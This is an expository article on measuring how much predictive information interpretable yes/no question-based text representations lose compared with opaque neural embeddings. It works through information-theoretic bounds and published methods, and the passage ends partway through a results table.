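# Measuring what yes/no questions miss compared with an opaque embedding

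## What a question-defined representation is

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. Search engines, classifiers and statistical models in medicine or neuroscience use embeddings because numbers are easier to compare than sentences. Two texts with similar embeddings count as similar, and a simple formula applied to an embedding can predict some property of the text. Usually a neural network computes the embedding, and nobody can state what any single number means. In their survey of the field, *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, Opitz, Moeller and colleagues (2025) describe interpretation as a persistent problem despite the wide use of embeddings.

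A question-defined representation consists of the answers to a fixed list of questions in ordinary language, with the same questions asked about every text. A person can read it, but it usually predicts somewhat less accurately than an opaque embedding. The size and source of that loss are harder to measure than one might expect, partly because the two representations are often less independent of each other than they look.

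Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, illustrate the idea with the sentence "A study shows that exercise is good for health." and three questions. Here are the answers beside the start of an embedding of the same sentence, with made-up values for the embedding:

| Coordinate | Question | Answer vector | Opaque embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
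| 1 | Is it about health? | 1 | 0.021 |
| 2 | Is it about politics? | 0 | −0.147 |
| 3 | Does it describe research? | 1 | 0.083 |
| 4 onwards | – | – | several hundred more numbers |

The rows do not correspond across the last two columns, so nothing links 0.021 to health. BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, produces 768 such numbers for a text, and any information about health is probably spread over many of them.

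The three questions are the *question set*, and the person or model that answers them is the *answerer*. The list (1, 0, 1) is the *answer vector*, A, and the neural network's list is the *opaque embedding*, Z. The *target*, Y, is what we want to predict from A or Z, such as a diagnosis, a rating or a brain response. The *predictive gap* is Z's score on new texts minus A's score on the same task.

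In symbols, a set of m questions turns a text x into

A(x) = (a₁(x), a₂(x), …, aₘ(x)),

where aᵢ(x) is 1 if the answerer's probability of "yes" to question i exceeds a threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. With τ at 0.5, a hesitant 0.51 and a confident 0.99 both become 1.

### Making the question set

The obvious way to get good questions is to ask an expert. *CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023) did this for hospital records. A radiologist on the team wrote 105 yes/no questions that a specialist would ask when sorting chest X-ray reports into diagnostic categories. They range from broad ones ("Is this patient normal?") to ones few people outside radiology would think of ("Does this patient have a stag's antler sign?"). For three other tasks, such as predicting whether a patient returns to hospital within 30 days, the team turned the ten most common diagnosis codes into questions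 and added two more, on whether the patient has a chronic illness and whether the condition is life-threatening.

McInerney and colleagues also warn against questions that only restate the target. If the target is death in hospital, "Is the patient at risk of death?" will predict it well, but a reader still has no idea what in the record led to the answer. They recommend questions that correlate with the target but differ from it. A question that restates the target can shrink the measured predictive gap without making the prediction any easier to understand.

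Hiring experts to write questions is expensive, and a list written for chest X-rays is no use for anything else. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) used a large language model (LLM), a network trained to continue text, to write the questions. They applied their method, QA-Emb, to predicting the brain activity of people listening to stories in an MRI scanner. They prompted GPT-4 for questions because nobody knows how to search directly through all possible question sets for the one whose answers predict best. In some of their six prompts, they simply asked for varied questions for classifying sentences from a first-person story. In another, they told the model to draw on the neuroscience and psychology literature, and in another they supplied sample sentences and questions already on the list and asked for complementary ones.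 The prompts yielded 674 questions. The paper also describes a loop in which the model summarises the texts with the largest prediction errors and then writes new questions about them.

A list of this kind usually needs pruning. Benara and colleagues used elastic net, a regression method that sets the weights of unhelpful inputs to exactly zero. One of their pruned lists has 29 questions, including "Does the sentence include dialogue?" and "Is the sentence grammatically complex?". It also has two versions of the same question, one on whether the sentence *mentions* a specific location or place and the other on whether it *references* one. The number of questions in a set is therefore only a rough guide to how much it covers.

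In *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) object that questions written from sample texts tend to be generic, so too many texts get a "yes". Their method, CQG-MBQA, has the language model contrast texts with each other. They computed opaque embeddings for 6.8 million texts and grouped them into 5,000 clusters. For each cluster, they showed GPT-4o-mini six texts from inside it, 18 from the three nearest clusters and 18 from elsewhere, and requested ten questions with the answer "yes" for all the inside texts and "no" for all the others. The texts from the nearest clusters do the most to rule out generic questions. For example, "Does it live in water?" doesn't separate whales and dolphins from sharks and rays. "Is it a mammal?" does, but it also gets a "yes" for giraffes and deer. A question about echolocation separates whales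 and dolphins from all of these other animals.

Language models do not reliably follow such instructions, so a filter comes next. For each question, GPT-4o-mini answers it for ten fresh texts, or probes: five from the question's own cluster, three from neighbouring clusters and two from the rest. The quality of the question is

quality = (number of "yes" on own-cluster probes ÷ 5) − (number of "yes" on other probes ÷ 5).

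A question with four "yes" answers inside the cluster and one outside scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A question answered "yes" for every text scores 0. With ten probes, the score can move only in steps of 0.2, so it distinguishes questions only coarsely. Sun and colleagues kept up to four of the best questions per cluster. To avoid near-duplicates in wording or meaning, they dropped any question whose embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of a question already kept. The final set has 9,614 questions.

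This procedure's quality formula doesn't include the target Y, so a question can score well and still be irrelevant to the task. The clusters come from an opaque embedding, so the questions are designed to capture distinctions already present in that embedding.

Later work changes where the contrasts come from or how fine they are. In *QIME*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier question sets for relying on surface-level contrasts, and base their own questions on a medical ontology, a formal catalogue of medical concepts and their relations. Oda and colleagues split clusters into smaller ones over four levels and link each specific question to a more general one, so that a reader can look at a few general questions instead of many specific ones.

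### Getting the answers

The most direct way to answer the questions is to call a language model once for every pair of text and question. McInerney and colleagues put the record and the question into a prompt for Flan-T5, an openly available model, and checked whether its most probable next word was "yes". They also computed a graded answer, the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If the model assigns 0.6 to "yes", 0.2 to "no" and the rest to other words, the graded answer is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. Benara and colleagues averaged the answers of two models under two prompts.

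Answering so many questions is expensive. Sun and colleagues estimate that answering 10,000 questions about each of the 8.8 million passages in MS MARCO, a standard collection for search research, would cost about $245,000, even with a cheap model and twenty questions per prompt.

Distillation, training a small model to copy the outputs of a large one, removes most of that computation. Benara and colleagues collected a language model's answers for about 123,000 ten-word snippets of the stories and trained RoBERTa, a smaller network, to reproduce them. The distilled model has 674 outputs, one per question, and computes them all in a single pass over the text.

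Sun and colleagues went further by freezing an existing embedding model and training one small classifier per question on top of it. Each classifier takes the opaque embedding and returns the probability of "yes". GPT-4o-mini supplied the training answers for about 1,000 texts per question, half of them from the question's own cluster. The estimated cost for MS MARCO drops to $41. Oda and colleagues obtain their answers in the same way.

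The saving has a consequence that is easy to overlook. If Cᵢ is the classifier for question i, with its output scaled to a probability, then

aᵢ = 1 if Cᵢ(Z) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

The text itself has dropped out. Two texts with identical embeddings get identical answers, whatever the texts contain. The whole answer vector is a function of Z, and everything it reveals about a target was in Z already. Suppose now that such an A predicts nearly as well as Z. This is evidence that the questions preserve much of what Z holds for that target. It is not evidence that questioning the text is, as a separate route, about as good as embedding it, because there was no separate route. A test of whether A adds anything to Z is likewise settled before anyone runs it, at least for a predictor flexible enough to compute the classifiers for itself. (A simple linear predictor may still do better on A than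 on Z. The classifiers are not linear, and they may have laid out in plain view something that was tangled up in Z.)

None of this follows when a language model answers from the text, because A and Z are then computed separately from the same words, and each can contain information that the other lost. A distilled model such as Benara and colleagues' RoBERTa computes its answers from its own internal embedding, so they are a function of that embedding but not of another network's embedding that a researcher chooses for the comparison. Likewise, the guarantee for frozen-embedding classifiers covers only the embedding they take as input.

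### The quantities behind the comparisons

*Held-out testing* means fitting a predictor on some texts and scoring it on others. A predictor that memorises the labels of 800 texts scores 100 per cent on those texts but, if there are two equally common labels, about 50 per cent on 200 new ones. Only the second score measures how well it predicts. Held-out testing matters more than usual here because A and Z generally differ in length, and a longer list gives the predictor more chances to fit coincidences in the training texts. Benara and colleagues fit their models on 79 or 82 stories, depending on the listener, and score them on two other stories. The questions should also be chosen without looking at the test texts, since looking would give A an advantage.

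For numerical targets the usual scores are *correlation* and *R²*. Correlation measures how closely predictions and true values move together along a straight line, from −1 to 1. R² measures how much smaller the squared errors are than those of always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared deviations of the true values from their mean).

Suppose the true values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the predictions are 1.5, 2, 3, 3.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5 and the squared deviations of the true values from their mean add up to 5, so R² is 0.9. The correlation is 0.99. Adding 2 to every prediction leaves the correlation at 0.99 but lowers R² to −2.3, which is worse than always guessing the average. A gap in correlation is therefore not a substitute for a gap in R².

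*Ridge regression* is the predictor that Benara and colleagues use for brain responses. It gives each coordinate a weight, adds up the weighted coordinates, and picks the weights w that minimise

sum of squared errors + λ × (sum of squared weights).

The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Suppose two texts both get a "yes" to a single question, and their true values are 3 and 5. Without a penalty, the best weight is the average, 4. With λ = 2, it is (3 + 5) ÷ (2 + 2) = 2. This smaller weight fits the two texts less well, but the penalty keeps weights stable when there are hundreds of overlapping inputs. For example, if the same question about places appears twice, ridge regression splits the weight evenly between the copies. Unpenalised regression could give them weights of 100 and −98, which fit the data as well as 1 and 1.

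When the target is a category, the predictor should return a probability, which is scored by *log loss*. The loss for one text is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the true label. With base 2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A probability of 0.8 for the true label gives a loss of 0.32 bits, while a probability of 0.1 gives 3.32 bits, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Sun and colleagues train their classifiers with a weighted form of this loss, which is also called cross-entropy.

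*Entropy*, written H(Y), is the uncertainty about the target before anyone has looked at a text:

H(Y) = − sum over labels of p × log₂ p.

Two equally likely labels have an entropy of 1 bit. If one label covers 90 per cent of texts, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because the label is easier to guess.

*Conditional entropy*, H(Y|A), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once the answers A are known. For example, in a set of 100 film reviews, 50 are favourable and 50 get a "yes" to a single question. The favourable reviews include 45 of those with a "yes" and 5 of those with a "no". Either answer leaves a 90–10 split, so H(Y|A) is 0.47 bits. A predictor that assigns a 0.9 probability to a favourable review after "yes" and 0.1 after "no" has an average log loss equal to H(Y|A) on these reviews, and any other pair of probabilities does worse. This connects conditional entropy to log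 loss, which can be computed from a fitted model.

*Mutual information* is the difference between the two, the uncertainty that the answers remove:

I(Y;A) = H(Y) − H(Y|A).

In the example it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. When classifiers on a frozen embedding Z produce the answers A, A is a function of Z, so I(Y;A) can equal I(Y;Z) but never exceed it. This limit applies to the total information in each, and a ridge regression may not find all of that information.

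### Where a gap can come from

If Z predicts better than A on held-out texts, one possible reason is that a useful question was never asked. While annotating 50 test reports, the radiologist working with McInerney and colleagues noticed many findings that the 105 questions didn't cover but that would probably have helped. The remedy is to add the missing questions, if someone can identify them.

The question may instead be in the set but be answered wrongly. In the example Sun and colleagues use to introduce their method, a language model answers "yes" to "Is the article about AI?" for the text "Apple is a technology company." The text does not mention AI, and a strict reader would say no. In a real answer vector, such errors add noise to the coordinate and can also change its meaning, so that a column labelled "about AI" tracks something closer to "about technology". Adding new questions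 does not correct these errors. McInerney and colleagues raise this concern about their own features, noting that in general they cannot easily verify that the model's answer tracks the property the expert had in mind.

The remaining possibility is that Z holds content that no short question names. Some mixture of tone, topic and sentence rhythm might predict a rating well even though English has no phrase for it. The methods themselves keep such content out of the questions. The CQG-MBQA prompt requests concise questions and discourages "and" and "or", because in early trials the model kept joining two conditions to get the required answers. The rule is sensible for readability, but the downstream predictor must then reconstruct any property that exists only as a combination, and a linear predictor may be unable to do so.

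The word "short" matters here because, with no limit on length, a question could list every text that should get a "yes". Questions could then capture any content, but they wouldn't be readable. How much of a gap is due to unnameable content therefore depends on how long and complicated a question may be, and the measurement is well defined only if it sets those limits.

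## Defining and bounding what is missing

To divide a gap among these causes, we need to measure how much the answers miss. Subtracting A's score from Z's is not enough, because the difference can be zero even when the answers miss a lot.

Suppose a company sorts messages into four equally common queues: billing complaints, billing enquiries, delivery complaints and delivery enquiries. The only question in the set is "Is it a complaint?", and the opaque embedding encodes only the topic, billing or delivery. The queue has an entropy of 2 bits, and the answer A and the embedding Z each supply one. A predictor with either one picks the right queue half the time, so the predictive gap is zero, even though a predictor with both is always right.

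*Missing information* is the amount by which Z reduces the uncertainty about the target for someone who already has the answers:

I(Y;Z|A) = H(Y|A) − H(Y|A,Z).

For the messages, H(Y|A) is 1 bit and H(Y|A,Z) is 0, so the answers miss 1 bit. The missing information is never negative, because knowing Z as well as A cannot increase the average uncertainty about Y.

### How losses cancel

To see how missing information relates to the gap, add up everything that A and Z together tell about Y. One can start with A and then add Z, or start with Z and then add A:

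I(Y;A,Z) = I(Y;A) + I(Y;Z|A)

I(Y;A,Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;A|Z).

The totals are the same, so

I(Y;Z) − I(Y;A) = I(Y;Z|A) − I(Y;A|Z).

The left side is the gap in bits, and the right side is what the answers miss minus what the embedding misses. For the messages, the gap is 1 − 1 = 0. A gap of 0.1 bits could be 0.1 − 0 or 0.6 − 0.5, and A can even score higher than Z while missing half a bit that Z contains.

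Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) faced the same problem in *Conditional probing*, where they studied what the layers of a language model encode. They imagine a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't determine it. Few words are ambiguous, so this representation predicts parts of speech worse than the words alone do, even though everything it encodes is missing from them. They therefore measured two things for the layers of ELMo, a 2018 language model: how much better a layer predicts than context-free word vectors, and how much it adds when combined with them. For broad parts of speech, ELMo's upper layer scored 0.16 bits above the word vectors but added 0.20 bits when combined with them. By the identity above, which also holds for the simple predictors they used, the layer lacked 0.04 bits that the word vectors held.

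In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) therefore count two representations as equivalent for a task only if both conditional terms are zero. They connect this to *stitching*, which means training a map from one representation to another and feeding its output to a predictor built for the second. If the predictor works as well on the output of a map from A as it does on the real Z, the answers lack nothing that this predictor gets from Z. Testing whether Z lacks something in A requires a map from Z to A.

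### When the answers come from the embedding

One of the two terms vanishes when classifiers on a frozen embedding produce the answers. A is then a function of Z, so H(Y|A,Z) = H(Y|Z) and

I(Y;A|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|A,Z) = 0.

If the answers A are a function of the embedding Z, they contain no information about Y that Z lacks, so I(Y;Z) − I(Y;A) = I(Y;Z|A). The gap in bits is then exactly the information the answers miss. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* for any baseline that is a function of the representation under study. For the answers of Oda and colleagues, Z must therefore come from UAE-large-v1, the model that produces the embeddings their classifiers use.

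Pimentel and colleagues take the argument further. An embedding is a list of real numbers, and two different sentences will almost never get exactly the same list. In principle, then, one could recover the sentence from the embedding, so the embedding holds as much information about any property as the sentence itself. By this strict standard Z has lost nothing, and I(Y;A|Z) is zero even when a language model answers from the text, provided that it always gives the same text the same answers.

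The same reasoning can make the answers look perfect. With thousands of questions, nearly every text in a collection may get a unique answer vector, which is enough to identify the text. Within that collection I(Y;Z|A) is then zero, however badly the questions suit the task. This doesn't show that a readable question set could capture everything in a useful form. Hewitt and colleagues give the extreme example of a code that assigns every sentence its own integer. The integer has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's embedding of the sentence, but hardly anyone could predict anything from it. Mutual information assumes a predictor of unlimited skill who knows exactly which labels go with which inputs.

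### What a limited predictor can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the unlimited predictor with a stated family of predictors, V, such as all linear ones. Their definitions are

H_V(Y|Z) = the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in V can reach from Z

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z),

where H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without any input. (Strictly, the lowest loss is a limit that predictors in V can approach as closely as one likes.) I_V(Z→Y) is the *usable information* in Z about Y. The family must allow a predictor to ignore its input, which a linear predictor does by setting its weights to zero. This condition keeps usable information from being negative.

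If V contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear predictors with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, usable information is the best attainable R² multiplied by the variance of the target. Researchers who compare linear regressions by R² are therefore comparing usable information.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so the encrypted and plain text have the same mutual information with the sender's plans. But any real reader can use only the plain text, so decryption creates usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this is consistent with the *data processing inequality*, the theorem that computing something from data cannot add information about a target. The computation only makes existing information easier to use.

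Yes/no answers A computed from an embedding Z can make its information easier to use, as decryption does for a message. Suppose Z has two coordinates. The first is +1 if a comment's wording is positive and −1 if it is negative, and the second does the same for the events the comment describes. All four combinations are equally common. A comment is sarcastic if the signs differ, and moderators remove exactly the sarcastic comments. A linear predictor can only add up weighted coordinates, and no choice of weights helps it guess from Z which comments are removed. Its best strategy is to give every comment a removal probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit, so Z has no linearly usable information about removal. A nonlinear classifier can multiply the coordinates to answer "Is the comment sarcastic?". A linear predictor can then predict removal perfectly from this answer, so A has 1 bit more linearly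 usable information than Z, although A is computed entirely from Z.

A linear predictor can also make the questions seem to miss something that their answers contain. Suppose the target depends on whether the answers to two questions differ, and the embedding has a coordinate for this. The answers determine the target, so I(Y;Z|A) is zero, but a linear predictor can't extract it from them and gains a full bit when it is given Z. A linear predictor alone therefore can't show whether content is absent from the answers or present in a form it can't use. If a more flexible predictor closes the gap, the answers contained the content.

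Hewitt and colleagues extended the definition to several inputs, so that the usable version of missing information is

I_V(Z→Y|A) = H_V(Y|A) − H_V(Y|A,Z),

and the earlier identity keeps its form:

I_V(Z→Y) − I_V(A→Y) = I_V(Z→Y|A) − I_V(A→Y|Z).

However, the last term can now be nonzero even when A is computed from Z. For the sarcastic comments, it is 1 bit. It is guaranteed to be zero only if the predictors in V can perform the classifiers' computations themselves. With linear predictors, then, even the gap of a frozen-embedding method is a net figure, and it may be smaller than the amount of information the answers miss.

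Researchers disagree about which family of predictors to choose. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the best-performing predictor available, however complex, because it comes closest to the true mutual information. Hewitt and colleagues reply that mutual information is not the goal, and that the family should reflect a hypothesis about how a representation encodes the information. For a question set, the natural choice is the family that people will use with the answers. This is usually linear, because a complicated predictor is hard to interpret even when the answers are readable. Repeating the measurement with a flexible predictor would show how much the result depends on this choice.

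Restricting the family of predictors also makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues prove that for linear predictors with bounded weights and data, the upper bound on the estimate's error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so using four times as many texts halves the bound.

### An upper and a lower bound

The information that the answers miss in the strict sense, I(Y;Z|A), can still be bracketed without any assumption about the predictor. The upper bound comes from a model that sees only the answers. Pimentel and colleagues write the expected log loss of any such model as

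L_A = H(Y|A) + K_A,

where K_A is the average penalty for stating probabilities that differ from the true ones. The penalty is never negative, so L_A is at least H(Y|A). The embedding cannot remove more uncertainty than there is, and therefore

I(Y;Z|A) ≤ H(Y|A) ≤ L_A.

In the earlier example with 100 film reviews, one question left a 90–10 split and 0.47 bits of uncertainty. A model that instead predicts probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent has a loss of 0.52 bits, so no embedding, existing or future, can add more than 0.52 bits of information to the answer. Calculating this bound doesn't require an embedding, but the bound is often loose because some of the remaining uncertainty may be noise in the labels, which no representation of the text can remove.

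The argument works only for a discrete target, because the entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative. It also applies to the *expected* loss. The average loss on 200 held-out reviews may fall below the expected loss by chance, so the safe figure to report is the upper end of a confidence interval.

The lower bound comes from the limited capacity of yes/no answers. A list of answers cannot tell more about a target than it contains in total, and its total is at most the sum of the entropies of the single answers:

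I(Y;A) ≤ H(A) ≤ h(p₁) + h(p₂) + … + h(pₘ).

Here pᵢ is the share of texts that get a "yes" to question i, and h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) is the entropy of a yes/no answer. Since I(Y;A|Z) is never negative, the identity from the start gives

I(Y;Z|A) ≥ I(Y;Z) − I(Y;A) ≥ I(Y;Z) − [h(p₁) + … + h(pₘ)].

I(Y;Z) is itself unknown, but the log-loss argument works for the embedding too. If L_Z is the expected loss of a model that predicts from Z, then I(Y;Z) ≥ H(Y) − L_Z, and

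I(Y;Z|A) ≥ H(Y) − L_Z − [h(p₁) + … + h(pₘ)].

All the errors in this chain weaken the bound without making it false. For example, a badly trained embedding model raises L_Z, which loosens the bound. However, the bound requires answers of 1 or 0. Graded answers such as 0.75 can take many values, so each can carry more than one bit, including information unrelated to its question.

### Finding one document among 5,210

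Benara and colleagues also tried their method on document search, with 5,210 documents from MS MARCO. Suppose that someone picks one of these documents at random and reveals only its answer vector, and that we have to name the document. (Real search is harder, because the query and the document are different texts.) Naming one of 5,210 equally likely documents takes log₂ 5,210 ≈ 12.35 bits. Assume, for the sake of the example, a set of 35 questions that each get a "yes" for 5 per cent of documents. One such answer has an entropy of

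h(0.05) = 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074 ≈ 0.286 bits,

so 35 of them carry at most 10.02 bits. At least 2.32 bits of uncertainty remain. An embedding that differs for every document identifies it completely, so this is also a lower bound on the missing information.

Fano's inequality converts the 2.32 bits into an error rate. Let P be the probability that our best guess is wrong, and N the number of documents. Someone who wanted to clear up all the uncertainty after our guess could do it in two steps. They would first tell us whether the guess is wrong, which is worth at most h(P) bits. If it is, they would tell us which of the other N − 1 documents is the right one, which is worth at most log₂(N − 1) bits. Hence

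H(Y|A) ≤ h(P) + P × log₂(N − 1).

There is a simpler and slightly weaker form, which *Rethinking Fano's Inequality in Ensemble Learning* (2022) sets out beside the exact one. It replaces h(P) with its maximum of 1 and N − 1 with N:

P ≥ (H(Y|A) − 1) ÷ log₂ N = (2.32 − 1) ÷ 12.35 ≈ 0.11.

No method of reading the 35 answers can get the error rate below about 11 per cent. Solving the exact form numerically raises this lower bound to about 14 per cent. *A Mathematical Theory of Interpretation* (2026) proves a general result in the same way, by adding up the capacities of several labels, subtracting the sum from the information needed, and applying Fano's inequality to the remainder.

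Fano's inequality gives a valid lower bound of 14 per cent on the error rate, but the true rate is likely to be far higher. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) shows that the inequality is exact only when the chance of error is the same whatever the guess and the errors are spread evenly over all the wrong candidates. Answer vectors don't meet these conditions, because we confuse a document only with others that have the same answers. If the 35 questions are independent of each other, about 865 of the 5,210 documents get a "no" to every question, and the whole collection has only about 1,850 different answer vectors on average. The best we can do is name one document per vector, which is right for 1,850 ÷ 5,210, or 36 per cent, of documents. The error rate is then 64 per cent.

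### Where the capacity bound stops helping

The bound has force only while the answers have too little capacity for the task. At a 5 per cent yes rate that ends at 44 questions, whose combined capacity of 12.6 bits already exceeds the 12.35 bits needed. If half the documents get a "yes" to each question, 13 questions are enough. Published question sets are much larger:

| Question set | Questions | Capacity at an assumed 5% yes rate |
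|---|---|---|
| The example above | 35 | 10 bits |
| Oda and colleagues, second level | 861 | 247 bits |
| Benara and colleagues, document search | 2,000 | 573 bits |
| Oda and colleagues, fourth level | 13,914 | 3,985 bits |
| Oda and colleagues, baseline without levels | 16,419 | 4,702 bits |

For sets of this size the lower bound is negative, which is uninformative because missing information cannot be negative. The same happens with small sets if the target is simple. A yes/no target such as readmission to hospital has at most 1 bit of entropy, and four questions with a 5 per cent yes rate can already carry more than that. In practice the capacity bound is useful only for short question lists and targets with very many possible values.

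Adding up the entropies also overstates the capacity of a long list. Questions overlap, as the two about places in Benara and colleagues' pruned list do, and the sum counts their shared content twice. Much of the remaining content is irrelevant to the target. A set can therefore have a capacity of 4,000 bits and still lack the one bit that matters for the target, and for large sets only a fitted model can detect this.

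### Why the difference of two losses is only an estimate

The usual way to measure missing information with fitted models is to train one on the answers and another on the answers and the embedding together, and to subtract their held-out log losses. Each loss exceeds the corresponding entropy by its own penalty, so the expected difference is

L_A − L_AZ = I(Y;Z|A) + K_A − K_AZ.

Each loss is an upper bound on an entropy, so the difference between the losses can be larger or smaller than the difference between the entropies. Suppose the answers really miss 0.10 bits. The model with both inputs has hundreds of extra coordinates to fit, so its loss may exceed the entropy by 0.15 bits, while the answer-only model's loss exceeds it by 0.02. The measured difference is then −0.03 bits, even though the missing information cannot be negative. If the answer-only model's loss is instead 0.12 bits too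 high and the other model's is 0.02 too high, the measured difference is 0.20 bits, twice the true amount. Pimentel and colleagues note that their own estimates can be negative for this reason and that they have no remedy.

Hewitt and colleagues' sentiment results include a small case of this. ELMo's lower contextual layer scored 0.18 bits above the word vectors but added only 0.17 bits to them. By the identity, the word vectors would have to add −0.01 bits to the layer.

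If the goal is to measure usable information, a linear model's failure to use nonlinear patterns is not an error, because usable information is defined relative to linear models. But training on limited data may not find the best linear model, and a finite test set adds chance variation. Either can make the measured difference too large or too small.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a strict limit on the lower bounds that any estimator can guarantee. If a method returns lower bounds on mutual information that hold with 99 per cent confidence for every possible distribution, the bounds it returns from N samples will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For 1,000 samples that is about 27 bits. The limit does not matter for a target with a handful of labels, but it rules out guaranteed measurements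 when a target shares hundreds of bits with the text. McAllester and Stratos recommend subtracting two log losses instead. In their experiments this gave more realistic values than estimators that maximise a lower bound, although it comes with no guarantee.

### Estimates for concept features

Most recent estimates of these quantities come from work on *concept bottleneck models*, networks that first predict a set of named concepts and then predict the target from the concepts alone. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure leakage, the information that predicted concept scores ĉ carry about the target beyond the true concepts c:

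I(Y;ĉ|c) = H(Y|c) − H(Y|ĉ,c).

The formula is the one for missing information, with the true concepts replacing A and the predicted scores replacing Z. The team estimated it as a difference of two log losses, after adjusting the classifiers' probabilities to match how often they were right. They tested the estimate on synthetic data with 50 or 200 concepts and 500 to 10,000 examples, setting the leakage to 30 different levels.

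The estimate mostly fell as leakage decreased, as it should, but how steadily depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable, and simple neural networks became erratic on noisy data. A few estimates were negative, all in the smallest setting. The test checked whether estimates move in the right direction, so it supports using them to rank representations more than it supports any particular number of bits.

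*ConceptM³oE* (2026) compares concept layers with an opaque representation in a model that classifies tissue samples. The opaque representation has 768 coordinates, and the concept version has two layers of 80, one for the visible form of the tissue and one for biomarkers. The estimated information about the target was about the same in the tissue-form layer as in the opaque representation, and slightly higher in the biomarker layer. The paper concludes that the concept layers lose negligible information. However, when the model had to express each concept as a single number, the estimate stayed near zero throughout training.

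This compares I(Y;Z) with I(Y;A), and as with the message queues, similar totals do not show that the contents are the same. The concept layers are also learned vectors that can hold much more than the concepts they are named after, and the biomarker layer receives the raw features directly. The near-zero result for single numbers is much less encouraging, and it is closer to what a set of yes/no questions would face.

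Other work uses such quantities to train models. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) penalises any information a concept's score carries about the input beyond the concept itself. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) limits the total information that passes from the input to the concepts, and reports better accuracy when the training objective explicitly controls this amount. None of these works estimates what an opaque embedding adds to the answers to a set of text questions.

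Anyone who makes that estimate also needs to know how much there was to miss. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained networks on simulated meta-analyses, in which the task is to combine the results of several studies. When the simulated data changed, the amount of R² that a network's internal states added to a simple baseline fell from 0.58 to 0.31, because the most that anything could have added fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The network captured about 95 per cent of the attainable amount both times, so it had not become worse at the task. Similarly, the information that yes/no questions miss can shrink because a new set of texts reveals less about the target. Dividing by the attainable amount corrects for this, although Garg warns that the resulting share will be too high if one underestimates that amount.

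## Comparing scores on text tasks

For simulated data, one can work out the most that any representation could achieve. Nobody knows this limit for real texts, so the usual stand-in is the score of a good opaque embedding. The comparison takes five steps:

1. Choose an opaque embedding as the *reference*.
2. Choose a *floor*, a readable representation that costs almost nothing. A common choice is a *bag of tokens*, which counts how often each word or piece of a word occurs in the text.
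3. Score the reference, the answers and the floor on the same texts with the same scoring rule.
4. Report the predictive gap, the reference's score minus the answers' score.
5. Report the *share covered*:

share covered = (answers' score − floor's score) ÷ (reference's score − floor's score).

If the floor scores 60, the answers 80 and the reference 90, the gap is 10 points and the share covered is 20 ÷ 30, or 67 per cent. With a floor of 78, the gap is still 10 points but the share falls to 2 ÷ 12, or 17 per cent, because counting words does almost as well as asking the questions. The share is negative if the answers do worse than the floor, and above 100 per cent if they do better than the reference.

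The third step is stricter than it sounds because two common evaluation programs give inconsistent results on the same seven similarity datasets (*ReverseEOL*, 2026).

### Similarity, retrieval and clustering

Sun and colleagues tested CQG-MBQA, their set of 9,614 questions, on three kinds of task. Most of the datasets come from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a public collection of tests with a leaderboard.

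None of these tasks involves fitting weights to a target. Similarity and retrieval rely on *cosine similarity*, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For two answer vectors, it is the number of questions answered "yes" for both texts, divided by the square root of the product of the two texts' "yes" counts. If one text has 100 "yes" answers, another has 64 and they share 40, the similarity is 40 ÷ 80 = 0.5. Every question counts equally, whether or not it matters for the task. This favours the opaque embeddings, because developers train most of them to give related texts a high cosine similarity.

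In the similarity task, people have rated how similar the two sentences in each pair are, usually from 0 to 5. The score is the *Spearman correlation*, which is the correlation between the ranks of the ratings and the ranks of the cosine similarities, so only the order of the pairs matters.

In the retrieval task, each query has one or more relevant documents, and the system ranks all documents by their similarity to the query. The score, *nDCG@10*, counts only the top ten. A relevant document at rank r adds 1 ÷ log₂(r + 1) to the total, which is then divided by the highest possible total. If there is one relevant document, the score is 1 when it comes first, 0.5 when it comes third and 0 when it comes eleventh.

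In the clustering task, an algorithm sorts texts into groups by their vectors, and the *V-measure* compares the groups with known topics. It is the harmonic mean of two quantities built from conditional entropy:

homogeneity = 1 − H(topic|group) ÷ H(topic)

completeness = 1 − H(group|topic) ÷ H(group).

Suppose there are four equally common topics, and the algorithm makes two groups that each contain two whole topics. Knowing the group removes one of the two bits of uncertainty about the topic, so homogeneity is 0.5. No topic is split between the groups, so completeness is 1. The V-measure is 0.67.

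The table gives the scores that Sun and colleagues report, multiplied by 100, along with the gaps and shares calculated from them. The reference is AnglE, an opaque embedding model.

| Dataset | Bag of tokens | CQG-MBQA | AnglE | Gap | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Similarity** | | | | | |
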